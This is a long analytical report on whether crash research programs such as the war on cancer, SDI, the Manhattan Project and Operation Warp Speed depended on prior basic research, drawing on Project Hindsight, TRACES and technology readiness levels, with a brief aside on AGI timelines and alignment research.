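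In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently found an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. The discovery explained how certain viruses could permanently change a cell's genes. It added to the excitement by raising hopes that viruses caused human cancer and that a drug could block them. But Temin himself said, "It would require fantastic luck for a useful therapy to come immediately."

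Most biomedical scientists opposed the panel's plan, and many thought the main obstacle to a cure was ignorance of the underlying biology. Philip Lee, a former assistant secretary of health, said that a Moon shot mainly takes money, people and facilities to put together what scientists already know, and that cancer was in no way comparable. Historians credit Sol Spiegelman, a geneticist at Columbia University, with comparing an all-out effort to cure cancer to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's law of gravity.

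Spiegelman thought the field was making great progress but was not ready for a crash program. He had already looked for Temin's enzyme in about 120 leukemia patients, and he told Newsweek that the work was revealing something central about the cancer cell.

Lasker's group replied that cancer was killing about 330,000 Americans a year, too many to wait for all the basic research. They wanted doctors to make the best use of what scientists had already found. Benno Schmidt, the investor who chaired the panel, later recalled critics saying that it wanted applied research "when we didn't have the fundamental knowledge to make our research productive". *Mission Possible?*, published by Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer center that Schmidt had supported, rejects the charge. The panel's plan did set aside money for basic research, but the promise of conquering cancer soon still depended on what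 scientists already knew.

### What scientists didn't know in 1971

Cancer is a hundred or more diseases in which cells multiply out of control. In 1971 scientists knew that radiation, some chemicals and some viruses could cause it, and suspected that all three did so by altering DNA. But they didn't know which genes were involved or what those genes normally did.

The first good explanation of how cells become cancerous came from research on a virus that gives chickens cancer. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Causes Cancer* (2003), much of what scientists now know about cancer comes from studying this virus, which carries a single cancer-causing gene. In the mid-1970s Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues found that healthy cells contain a close relative of that gene. This meant a cell could become cancerous through damage to its own genes, without any virus.

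Scientists then had to find the genes responsible in human tumors, which they had no way to do in 1971. A researcher interviewed by Annenberg Learner, an educational publisher, says that nobody could isolate a specific human gene before about 1977. He adds that without gene cloning, the field would still be in the "quagmire" of the mid-1970s.

Researchers also needed a map of normal human DNA to compare with the DNA of tumors, and they got a first draft only in 2000. Even this was only a start, as the cancer researcher Kaelin (2018) explains in *Is Everything Healthy in Cancer Research?*, because researchers have found cancer-causing mutations in hundreds of genes and a tumor usually needs several of them. No two cancers have the same combination, and cells within one tumor can differ enough for some to survive a treatment that kills the rest. Kaelin argues that cancer remains mainly a scientific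 problem, whereas the Moon landing was an engineering one.

### What the money bought

The number of Americans who die of cancer has grown partly because the population is larger and older, so researchers usually adjust the death rate for age. By Rettig's figures, the adjusted rate rose from 112 deaths per 100,000 people in 1930 to 130 in 1968. In 1980, when Rauscher had hoped it would be down by a third, it was slightly higher than when Nixon gave his speech. It kept rising until about 1991, then fell, and by 2000 it was roughly what it had been at the time of the speech.

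Results have improved since then. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* estimates that the adjusted cancer death rate in high-income countries fell by 27.3 percent over those 33 years, though Rauscher had expected a larger drop in nine years.

Schmidt had promised a great deal in 1970, but by 1977 he was asking for patience. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* quotes a report from that year in which he called the program a vast undertaking that needed steady support. According to Aberlin's *Shooting for the Moon*, Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran the institute from 2002 to 2006, still repeatedly named 2015 as the year by which doctors could defeat cancer.

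The funding from the National Cancer Act of 1971 still did a lot of good. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* credits the act with greatly promoting basic research and lists three practical successes of the following decades: the leukemia drug imatinib, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and treatments that help the immune system attack tumors. Nobody could have designed imatinib in 1971, because the drug blocks an abnormal protein, produced by a damaged gene, that had not yet been discovered.

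Before the act, the institute was already funding a directed search for a virus that causes human leukemia. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers, but Varmus (2017) argues that modern cancer biology grew mainly out of research on tumor viruses rather than traditional cancer research. A program based on a largely mistaken theory can evidently still support useful science, though not by the date its leaders promised.

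Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Moonshot Science*, add that money spent on cancer made rapid progress against HIV possible. Chemists first made AZT, the earliest drug against HIV, in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. It interferes with the same kind of enzyme that Temin and Baltimore found. These benefits don't show that a war on cancer was the best way to get them, because nobody knows what scientists would have done with the same money if nobody had promised a cure.

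### An AIDS vaccine, a missile shield and a thinking computer

In April 1984 the U.S. health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. The first American trial began in 1987, about a year later than she had hoped, but over the next three decades no vaccine protected people well enough to win approval.

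Scientists didn't know what kind of immune response would protect people from HIV. Most vaccines imitate an infection that many people recover from, but almost nobody clears HIV, which mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of the patient's cells. Researchers could hardly have described this problem in 1984, when they had only just identified the virus. Heckler's estimate was still rash, given how long vaccines usually take to develop.

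Research on retroviruses, the family HIV belongs to, was enough for scientists to develop an HIV drug within a few years, but not a vaccine. A field can therefore be ready for one goal but not for another that sounds very similar.

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative began with a speech in March 1983, in which he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Its researchers studied lasers, particle beams and other ways to destroy missiles in flight. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that every existing beam weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. The panel thought it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether such weapons could work. The government dropped the plan for a space-based shield in 1993, after spending about $30 billion.

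In this case people had objected early. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter told Congress's technology office that a near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The next year David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from one of the program's advisory panels. He argued that nobody could trust the software controlling the shield, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack.

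Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers within ten years that could reason and hold a conversation. Its engineers built machines that drew logical conclusions on many processors at once. But nobody knew how to give a computer the everyday knowledge that people use to understand language, and the project's explicit logical rules didn't supply it. Few companies wanted the machines, and ordinary computers soon caught up with them.

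The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that human understanding doesn't consist of following rules, but few governments heeded his warning. Britain and the United States started large computing programs of their own because they were worried about Japan's lead.

### Radar and penicillin

Looking at many programs under one management is fairer than finding more failures and blaming them all on missing science. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) study the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency through which Vannevar Bush ran American war research. It managed dozens of programs, including the early work on the bomb. Gross and Sampat warn that much of the history comes from participants who had policies to promote.

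The agency mostly avoided basic research. Conant, Bush's deputy, thought it should be done before a crisis, and that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". Radar suited this approach because physicists already understood how to send radio waves and detect their reflections. They lacked a source of short waves until a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron in the fall of 1940. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a laboratory that November with about 20 scientists, and it grew to nearly 4,000 people. By 1945 the military had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar.

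Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold stopped bacteria from growing, and about ten years later a team at Oxford purified the substance responsible, penicillin. The agency tried to grow the mold in bulk and, at the same time, to make penicillin from ordinary chemicals. The second route required first working out the structure of the penicillin molecule.

Growing the mold worked. Companies produced about 40 million units of penicillin a month in 1942 and nearly 650 billion a month by June 1945. At roughly a million units per patient, output rose from enough for 40 people a month to enough for 650,000. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

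The attempt to synthesize penicillin involved nine companies, two universities and a government department. Some of the scientists promised results in months, but they were still struggling when the mold-growers succeeded and the agency closed the program. The chemist John Sheehan did not achieve a practical synthesis until 1957. Gross and Sampat note that the wartime work helped chemists develop improved penicillins in the 1950s. They add that running both programs may have led some companies to put off building mold factories, for fear that synthetic penicillin would make the factories worthless.

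The two penicillin programs are the best comparison in this history because they involved the same agency, war and drug. The main difference was that one required knowledge nobody had. The comparison is imperfect because the chemists also had trouble getting enough penicillin to study, and British and American teams shared too little information.

The penicillin program also shows that a program can succeed without much theory. The companies made penicillin by the ton without knowing its molecular structure, because the mold already produced it and they only had to grow more mold.

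### The cases side by side

The table below grades a program's stock of knowledge as ample if its scientists already had most of what the goal required. It splits some programs into parts that started with very different stocks.

| Program | Stock at the start | Main gap | Reached its goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb | Ample | Factories to separate uranium-235 | Yes |
| Apollo as a whole | Ample | Large rockets; experience of rendezvous | Yes |
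| COVID-19 vaccines | Ample | Proof from large trials | Yes |
| Wartime radar | Ample | Reliable short-wave equipment | Yes |
| Penicillin from mold | Ample | Production in bulk | Yes |
| AIDS drugs | Ample | A drug that blocked the virus in patients | Yes |
| German atomic bomb | Ample, in print | Large-scale uranium separation | No |
| Synthetic penicillin | Thin | Structure of the molecule | No |
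| War on cancer | Thin | Which genes cause cancer, and how | No |
| HIV vaccine | Thin | An immune response that protects | No |
| Missile shield | Thin | Beams powerful enough; software people could trust | No |
| Fifth Generation | Thin | A way to give computers everyday knowledge | No |
| Plutonium bomb | Thin | A way to set it off | Yes |
| Steady burning in the F-1 engine | Thin | A theory of unstable combustion | Yes |
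| Drugs for childhood leukemia | Thin | The cause of the disease | Partly, by 1971 |

Six of the seven programs that began with ample earlier research succeeded, while five of the eight that began with little failed outright. People who think crash programs depend on earlier research would predict this pattern, but these are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the proportions mean little and the exceptions are more informative.

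Germany had the published physics but never fully committed to building a bomb. The three programs that succeeded with little earlier research also had a quick way to tell whether an idea worked. Engineers working on the F-1 rocket engine set off small bombs inside it to see whether the combustion would become steady again. Doctors treating leukemia could count the cancer cells in a child's blood within weeks, so they could find useful combinations of drugs without knowing what caused the disease.

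Many of these failures may have been due more to a lack of good tests than to a lack of theory. An HIV vaccine trial takes years, and a missile shield can be fully tested only in a war. But this explanation doesn't fit synthetic penicillin, because chemists could easily check whether a substance they had made killed bacteria, and they still failed. Quick tests help most when people already have something that partly works.

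### How far Casadevall and Fang are right

Casadevall and Fang argue that a moonshot needs enough basic science for people to concentrate on engineering. They write that these projects can succeed when "earlier generations have invested in basic-science research", often without knowing where it would lead. They count the atomic bomb, Apollo, AIDS drugs, the Human Genome Project and the control of SARS and Ebola among the successes, and Nixon's war on cancer as the one clear failure.

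The table gives moderate support to the claim that large programs need a stock of existing knowledge, but much less to the claim about who produced that knowledge. Casadevall and Fang themselves trace Apollo partly to German missiles and AZT to the search for cancer drugs, both practical efforts. Health workers contained SARS mostly by finding and isolating patients, which people knew how to do long before they knew about viruses.

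A bigger difficulty is that Casadevall and Fang don't say how much understanding is enough. They describe the Human Genome Project as a triumph of decades of fundamental science, but its researchers had to develop better ways of reading DNA along the way. Someone judging the project in 1990 could have decided that enough was already known, or too little. Casadevall and Fang both edit scientific journals and were writing in favor of a new cancer program, so they had no particular reason to settle the matter. They think crash programs are worth the risk because even failures bring benefits.

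### Could anyone have known?

After any program fails, people can blame missing science, because researchers who didn't find a cure obviously didn't know how to find one. If the plutonium bomb had failed, historians would probably now say the physicists had started too early.

One safeguard is to check whether anyone identified the gap in the science before the outcome was known. Experts identified it in advance for cancer and the missile shield. The gap was probably impossible to see at first for the HIV vaccine, and the people who knew most about the problem of synthetic penicillin were among the most confident.

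People also warned against programs that succeeded, and a government that listened to every skeptic would have missed fission, penicillin and mRNA vaccines. Gross and Sampat report that the leaders of American war research disagreed in 1940 about whether fission deserved military funding, and that some people doubted penicillin. In 2020 some experts gave mRNA vaccines almost no chance of success.

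The warnings about cancer were better than most because they were specific. Critics said that nobody understood how a normal cell turns malignant, and a general cure for cancer depended on knowing that. The doubts about mRNA vaccines were mostly that they had no track record, and a few months of trials could provide one.

Even a correct warning doesn't prove that missing science was the main reason a program failed. The Soviet Union could have answered a missile shield by building more missiles, however good the lasers were. Doctors already understood the cause of a large part of the cancer death toll. Rettig points out that the rising death rate reflected a dramatic increase in lung cancer among men, caused mainly by smoking. *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers* shows that the lung cancer death rate among American men fell by about 2.3 percent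 a year from 1999 to 2011, and by about 4.4 percent a year after that. New drugs contributed to the later decline, but much of the improvement came from men quitting smoking or never starting. In 1971, reducing smoking was probably the fastest way to reduce cancer deaths, and it required no new biology.

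## How much do practical advances draw on undirected research when the links are counted?

In the 1960s and 1970s, American researchers tried to settle the argument about basic research by counting. They took a set of successful inventions, listed the pieces of research behind each one, and worked out what share had been done with no practical goal. One study put the share at 0.3 percent and another at about 70 percent, mostly because the two groups chose to count different things.

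### Project Hindsight

By 1966 the U.S. Defense Department was spending about $1.4 billion a year on science and technology research, and critics wanted to know what it was getting for the money. The department picked 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a cargo plane, a howitzer and a night-vision scope. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes the investigation that followed.

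A team of scientists and engineers compared each system with an older one that did roughly the same job, and looked for anything new. They asked the engineers who had built the new system where each new feature came from, then asked whoever those engineers named, and so on until they reached the person who had the idea. They counted "events", in each of which somebody had a new idea and tested it. Each team had about three months, and together the teams documented 710 events.

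They classed 91 percent of the events as research in technology and 9 percent as research in science. In 61 percent of cases the researchers had been working toward a specific system, and in another 27 percent toward a general technical need. The Defense Department had directly paid for 85 percent of the events, although it had provided only about 60 percent of the country's spending on such research.

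Chalmers Sherwin, the official who started the project, and Raymond Isenson, the Army colonel who ran it, published a summary, *Project Hindsight*, in 1967. It reported that only 10 percent of the innovations in the new weapons had existed when engineers designed the older ones. Undirected science accounted for 0.3 percent of the 710 events, or about two.

The investigators had traced most technology back only to about 1945, and some of the science to 1935, so that result is weaker evidence against undirected research than it looks. Sherwin and Isenson wrote that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. According to the final report, counting each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would have given a total far larger than the number of events. Engineers constantly used undirected research, but most of it was old enough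 to be in their textbooks.

The count was fairly repeatable. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately and found much the same pattern of funding and costs, although one examined almost 40 percent more events. The count may still have understated universities' contributions. The team studying Minuteman II complained that companies were eager to report their contributions, while government laboratories and universities had less reason to.

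### TRACES

An early version of the Hindsight findings worried the National Science Foundation, the government agency that pays for much of the country's undirected research. The foundation commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covered five inventions: oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a way for chemists to study molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas.

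TRACES follows some histories back to the 1850s. Its account of ferrites begins with work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895, covers telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. Across all five inventions, it classes about 70 percent of the events as research without a mission.

They also recorded when the events happened. The table shows how much of each kind of research was complete at various times before the invention appeared.

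| Years before the invention | Research without a mission | Mission-directed research |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 percent | 22 percent |
| 20 | 70 percent | 38 percent |
| 10 | 85 percent | 62 percent |

### Ten advances in medicine

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine in the journal *Science*. They took ten major clinical advances, identified the papers essential to them, and asked what each paper's researchers had been trying to do. About 41 percent of the papers had no clinical aim. Supporters of basic research have cited the study ever since. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) defended it after a speaker criticized it at a panel discussion.

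Comroe and Dripps also classed 62 percent of the key papers as basic research. Since only 41 percent lacked a clinical aim, at least 21 percent must have been basic research by people who studied how the body works because they wanted to treat patients. Quoting only the 62 percent can make medicine look far more dependent on undirected research than the study found, because 59 percent of the key papers had a clinical aim.

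### Why the answers differ

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Mostly improved versions of existing weapons | New civilian inventions |
| How far back | About 20 years, with some science to 1935 | As far as the 1850s |
| Who sorted the events | Teams using shared definitions | A separate team for each invention |
| Who paid | Defense Department | National Science Foundation |
| Share without a practical goal | 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

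The most obvious difference between the studies is how far back they looked. A hypothetical device goes on sale in 1965 and depends on ten pieces of research. Six were undirected and were completed in 1919, 1926, 1930, 1934, 1938 and 1949. The other four were mission-directed and date from 1950, 1953, 1957 and 1961.

| Period searched | Undirected | Mission-directed | Undirected share |
|---|---|---|---|
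| 20 years (1945–65) | 1 | 4 | 20 percent |
| 50 years (1915–65) | 6 | 4 | 60 percent |

Investigators who agreed on every fact about the device would conclude that it came mainly from practical research if they used the shorter period, and the opposite if they used the longer one.

The TRACES figures suggest that the 20-year limit explains only part of the disagreement, although the National Science Foundation's supporters often attribute all of it to that. Suppose there were 100 events, 70 undirected and 30 mission-directed. By 20 years before the invention, 49 of the undirected events (70 percent) and about 11 of the others (38 percent) had happened. An investigator who looked back only 20 years would miss these and find 21 undirected events and 19 mission-directed ones, so the undirected share would fall from 70 percent to about 53 percent. The real figure would probably be a little lower,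 because some of the other 30 events were product development, which tends to come late, but it would still be far above 0.3 percent.

Much of the remaining difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of cases. Hindsight counted only what a new weapon had and its predecessor lacked. If an old computer and its replacement both used ferrite memories, Hindsight would leave out the discovery of ferrites. TRACES started with inventions that had no close predecessor, so it had to explain where the whole idea came from. A crash program can resemble either case. Von Braun's engineers were largely enlarging rockets that already flew, while the atomic bomb's designers had no earlier version to improve on.

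The two groups also defined undirected research differently. In Hindsight, a scientist working on a recognized general problem counted as having a mission. In TRACES, mission-directed research had to serve a specific application. If a physicist studied magnetic ceramics because telephone engineers needed better materials, but had no product in mind, the research could therefore count as directed in Hindsight and undirected in TRACES.

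Both studies gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted no more than a better way to weld aluminum. Hindsight's investigators defended this by pointing out that a transistor would be little use in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and heavy. The computer did need all of its parts, but a missile program could have paid someone to develop a small capacitor. It could hardly have ordered the transistor before anyone understood how electrons behave in solids.

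Each agency also got a result that suited it. The Defense Department found that its own money had produced most of what it used, and the foundation found that undirected research lay behind everything it examined. The investigators published their definitions, so this doesn't mean that anyone cheated, but neither percentage should carry much weight without those definitions.

### What a count of events leaves out

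*The Relationship Between Science and Technology*, an article in *Research Policy*, lists at least six ways in which science contributes to technology. The tracing studies were best at finding one of these, the supply of new ideas. Science also gives engineers ways to judge whether a design is feasible, and it produces laboratory instruments and methods that are later used in industry.

Hindsight's investigators also thought undirected research had done more for weapons by training people than by supplying ideas. About 92 percent of the contributors whose backgrounds they knew had degrees in science or engineering. The 23 universities that received the most military research money had awarded about a quarter of the country's doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering, but slightly more than half of the contributors with doctorates had earned them there. The investigators admitted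 that these universities also attracted better students, so the research money may not fully explain the difference.

Patents cite earlier patents and scientific papers, so researchers can now trace some of the links by computer for huge numbers of inventions, without asking experts to choose a few famous ones. But inventors may cite a paper they didn't need, and they seldom cite the textbook that taught them the subject. Kiszewski and colleagues' count of vaccine grants had a similar gap because it missed biology papers that didn't mention vaccines.

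Changes in public funding offer a better test of cause and effect. If a government gives one field more money for reasons unrelated to its prospects, economists can compare the inventions that follow with those in similar fields that got no increase, and so estimate what would have happened without the extra research. This method still measures the slowest benefits poorly, because economists would have to follow the fields for decades and separate the effect of the extra money from everything else that happened.

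### What the delay means for a program with a deadline

The studies agree more about how long research took to be used than about how much of it was undirected. In Project Hindsight, the results of basic research done to solve an assigned problem took a median of nine years to enter a weapon's design. Some undirected research took 20 years or more. Even highly applied work often needed five to ten years before engineers could fit it into a large system. In TRACES, undirected research peaked 20 to 30 years before the invention.

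Apollo had eight years, the Manhattan Project about three, and Operation Warp Speed less than one. At the usual pace of research, most new science that these programs funded on their first day would have come too late for them to use.

Crash programs can put research to use faster than usual. Physicists at Los Alamos discovered the problem with reactor-made plutonium in 1944 and had built a bomb that got around it by the next year. The nine-year delay reported in Hindsight probably includes a lot of waiting, since a finished result may sit unused until the military orders a new weapon. But Hindsight looked back only 20 years, so it couldn't find many delays longer than that, and the typical delay may be longer than it reported. It also studied only research that somebody eventually used.

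By the same count of 100 events, nearly four-fifths of the research behind the TRACES inventions was complete ten years before they appeared. A ten-year program to create one of these inventions would have depended heavily on undirected research, but it would have had little reason to fund more, because only 15 percent of the undirected work took place in the last ten years. Someone can therefore believe that undirected research matters a great deal and still think that a program with a close deadline should spend its money on other things.

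The weapons programs had to discover much more during development. For the Lance missile, 41 percent of the events happened after engineering development had begun, and for Minuteman II, 60 percent did. The military had started building Lance, the C-141 cargo plane and the Bullpup missile after being assured that the necessary knowledge was available. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, the dates of the events show that those assurances were wrong. Engineers had judged from experience with simpler systems and had been too optimistic.

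Some of those late discoveries could have come earlier. Hindsight compared systems that went straight into engineering with others, such as two naval mines, that first went through a stage of research and prototyping aimed at the finished weapon. Systems that skipped this stage typically began engineering with about three times as many unsolved problems. A funder that knows roughly what it will need can therefore deliberately build up some of the knowledge in advance, but at the usual pace it would have to start the scientific work about a decade ahead.

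That is longer than the two to five years in which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks AGI could plausibly arrive. Alignment researchers may be able to move faster than these figures suggest, because none of the inventions in the three studies was software, which can reach users without a new factory or a clinical trial.

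## Can a field's readiness for a crash program be assessed?

Project Hindsight found that engineers were sometimes too optimistic about whether a weapon was ready to build. Governments have since tried to replace that kind of judgment with a score. The most common is the technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 to 9.

A NASA researcher created the first version of the technology readiness scale in 1974, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It had seven levels, which nobody formally defined until 1989. GAO did much to spread the scale. The Department of Defense's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) says that the department endorsed it in 2001, two years after an influential GAO study recommended using it more widely.

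That study, GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), illustrates most of the levels with an imaginary aircraft radio. The table simplifies the definitions in the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels* and adds examples for levels 1, 2 and 4.

| Level | What people have shown | The aircraft radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold | Physicists know that radio waves can carry a signal |
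| 2 | The principles have a possible use | An engineer proposes a new kind of radio |
| 3 | Calculations and early tests support the idea | A key circuit works |
| 4 | Separate parts work in a laboratory | Each basic part works on a bench |
| 5 | The parts work together in a rough version | Hand-wired parts attached to plywood work as a radio |
| 6 | A prototype works in conditions that resemble real use | A properly built model works in laboratory tests |
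| 7 | A full-scale prototype works in nearly real conditions | The radio works in a realistic case aboard a substitute aircraft |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests | The final radio works in the intended cockpit, alongside the other equipment |
| 9 | The system works in actual use | The radio works on several missions |

### How an assessment works

Assessors begin by listing the critical technologies. A technology is critical if the system needs it to meet its goals and it is either new or used for a new purpose. An airplane needs wheels, but ordinary wheels wouldn't be on the list. Assessors usually find the critical technologies by breaking the system into parts on paper, and they should record why they left other parts out.

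Reviewers from outside the program then examine each technology's test results and give it a level based on what the engineers tested and how closely the conditions resembled real use. The program's managers respond in writing, and senior officials compare the levels with the level they require. GAO reports that experts consider a rating valid for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology is changing.

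GAO recommends at least level 6, and preferably 7, before full development begins. Most of the leading companies in its 1999 study waited for level 8. U.S. law used to require a senior official to certify that a major weapon's technology had worked "in a relevant environment". The law doesn't name a level, but that wording corresponds to level 6. Officials could waive the requirement to meet critical national security objectives.

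Congress loosened this rule in 2024. Under the current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§4252 Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, the official only has to confirm that they considered whether the technology has worked in such an environment. A weapon can apparently now enter full development with technology below level 6 if someone has considered the risk.

When a technology falls short, GAO says, managers can wait for it to mature, lower their requirements so that an older technology will do, or go ahead and try to catch up. Hughes, a satellite maker, waited more than ten years for better solar cells. A crash program can't wait that long, and its goal is fixed, so it usually has to go ahead. It may still be able to lower the requirements for a particular part, as NASA did when it chose a small lander and no longer needed the Nova rocket.

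### Do low ratings predict trouble?

For the 1999 study, GAO looked at 23 technologies, 19 of them military, and asked their managers what level each had reached when it entered a product's development. Products whose key technologies were at levels 6 to 8 were meeting their targets. Military programs that accepted technologies at level 5 or below ran well over budget and schedule. GAO gave full figures for four products:

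| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101 percent | 120 percent |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88 percent | 62 percent |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Four products can't establish much, however striking the pattern, especially as the two that went badly were Army weapons and the two that went well were commercial. GAO had picked the companies for their record of success. The managers were rating their own technologies in hindsight, and a manager whose project had gone badly might well remember the technology as less mature. GAO also notes that changes in the Comanche's funding and scope contributed to its problems.

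Two other military programs, a new attack submarine and an amphibious assault vehicle, seemed to support GAO's case. Both had started with more mature technologies and were within 15 percent of their estimates, but they were still early in development. The amphibious vehicle later had serious reliability problems and large overruns, and the Defense Department canceled it in 2011.

GAO has since found more examples of programs that began too early. Future Combat Systems was an Army plan for 14 weapon systems linked by a network. After five years and $12 billion, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature, and the program ended in 2011. A weather satellite program began with only one of its 14 critical technologies mature, and further testing showed that another was less mature than the program's managers had thought. GAO chose these cases to illustrate its advice, so they can't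 show how often programs with immature technologies go wrong.

The advice is still plausible, because one part that doesn't work can delay everyone building the rest. Industry experts told GAO that solving a technical problem before product development saves ten times as much as solving it afterward. But GAO was studying overruns, and a program can cost twice as much as planned and still reach its goal.

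### The ratings of the Warp Speed vaccines

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) applied the scale to a crash program, using a version that the U.S. health department had adapted for drugs and vaccines. In this version, a vaccine reaches level 6 by completing a small human safety trial, level 7 through larger trials and factory preparations, and level 8 through final trials and approval. Letters mark the stages within a level.

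| Vaccine | Type | Level in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 8A |
| Moderna | mRNA | 8A |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 7B |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 7B |
| Novavax | Purified protein | 6C |
| Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline | Purified protein | 6C |

GAO based the ratings on interviews, supporting documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. For four of the six vaccines, it had to rely partly on the companies' word.

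The ratings fairly summarize how far each vaccine had come, but they are little evidence of whether the scale can predict success. GAO gave a vaccine level 8A once the FDA had authorized it for emergency use, so the top two ratings just reflect the FDA's decision. Although Novavax was running its final trial, it got a 6 because it hadn't finished scaling up and validating its manufacturing process. It later won U.S. authorization, while AstraZeneca, rated one level higher, never did.

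The two lowest ratings also went to the protein vaccines, although theirs was the most established technology of the three.

### Rating the earlier programs in retrospect

A harder test is to apply the scale using only what was known before each program began. The ratings below are this report's own rough estimates, each for a technology that could have held its program back.

| Technology and date | Level | Main reason | What happened |
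|---|---|---|---|
| Gun-type uranium bomb, September 1942 | 3 | Laboratory-scale separation of uranium-235; no test of the bomb mechanism | Used in August 1945 |
| Implosion bomb, September 1942 | 1 or 2 | Little more than a suggestion | Tested in July 1945 |
| F-1 engine for a Moon rocket, May 1961 | 5 | Full-size engines ran, but often became unstable | Approved for crews in September 1966 |
| mRNA vaccines in general, January 2020 | 6 | Small human trials against other diseases | First authorization in December 2020 |
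| General cure for cancer, January 1971 | 1 | Nobody knew which genes were involved | Not achieved |

Each of these ratings is open to dispute. The gun-type bomb would rate a 4 if its firing mechanism counts as ordinary artillery, because scientists had already separated small amounts of uranium-235. A reviewer who thought that calculations about an untested explosion proved nothing might give it only a 2.

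In May 1961 NASA had not yet chosen its Moon rocket, so an assessor could have rated only the parts under development. The F-1 engine arguably deserved a 6, since engineers were running full-size versions on the ground, but its instability makes it hard to call a working prototype.

The vaccine rating depends on whether one rates the general technology or the COVID-19 vaccine itself. Moderna's earlier influenza trial supports a 6 for the technology, in line with the estimate D'Souza and colleagues cited. The COVID-19 vaccine was at level 3 by the health department's definitions, because researchers had only just identified a target and designed a candidate. An official who looked only at the new vaccine would have badly underestimated how close it was to being ready.

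The low rating for cancer applies only to a general cure. Some treatments, such as surgery for certain tumors and drugs for childhood leukemia, were already in regular use and would have rated a 9.

Only the vaccines met GAO's readiness standard of level 6. An official who followed it would have rejected the Manhattan Project and told NASA to wait for a better engine.

But the bomb and Apollo did have the trouble that GAO associates with immature technology, as both cost several times their early estimates. The U.S. government was willing to pay because it thought that coming second would be worse. Level 6 is a sensible threshold for a government that would rather wait than overspend, but a crash program makes sense only when waiting would be worse than overspending.

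Implosion is a more serious problem for the scale, because it rated about as low as a cure for cancer yet worked within three years. Physicists knew that implosion had to squeeze a ball of plutonium quickly and evenly, and they could practice on other metals, but in 1971 nobody knew what a general cure would have to do to a cancer cell. A list of critical technologies for the war on cancer would have consisted mostly of discoveries that nobody had made yet.

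Trying to write the list may therefore be more informative than the ratings. If experts can't name the parts a solution needs, or can name them only as questions, the field probably isn't ready for a deadline.

However, reviewers can be confident in a list that is wrong. In 1942, they would probably have listed a gun mechanism for the plutonium bomb and rated it about the same as the one for uranium, because nobody knew that it wouldn't work with reactor-made plutonium. They might not have listed implosion.

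### What a level doesn't measure

The levels measure how realistically people have tested something, and only the lowest ones depend much on how well people understand it. By 1966 the F-1 had passed the tests for carrying astronauts and would have rated about an 8, although engineers still couldn't fully explain why it was stable. The gun-type bomb would have rated low in 1942, although physicists understood its basic principle well. The scale covers working techniques but neglects the other three parts of a stock of knowledge, which are theory, measurements and trained people.

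The steps between levels are also unequal. Ford began work on voice controls for its cars in 1983 and took about ten years to get from the early levels to 6 or 7, then only two more to reach 8. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines went from level 3 to level 8 in 11 months. Because the numbers show only the order of the levels, averaging them is meaningless, and a system with one part at level 9 and another at level 1 is not halfway to working.

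How long each step takes can depend on how urgently people want the result. One vaccine company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing its mid-stage trial data before starting the final trials, but in 2020 it took three weeks. At least half of the companies began testing on people before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or running the studies at the same time. Past rates of progress may therefore make a technology look further from use than it would be in an emergency.

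But urgency doesn't help much if nobody knows how to take the next step, and the level doesn't show whether anyone does. An HIV vaccine that completes a small safety trial reaches level 6 on the health department's scale, the same level as Novavax's vaccine in January 2021. Yet three decades of HIV vaccine trials produced no approved vaccine.

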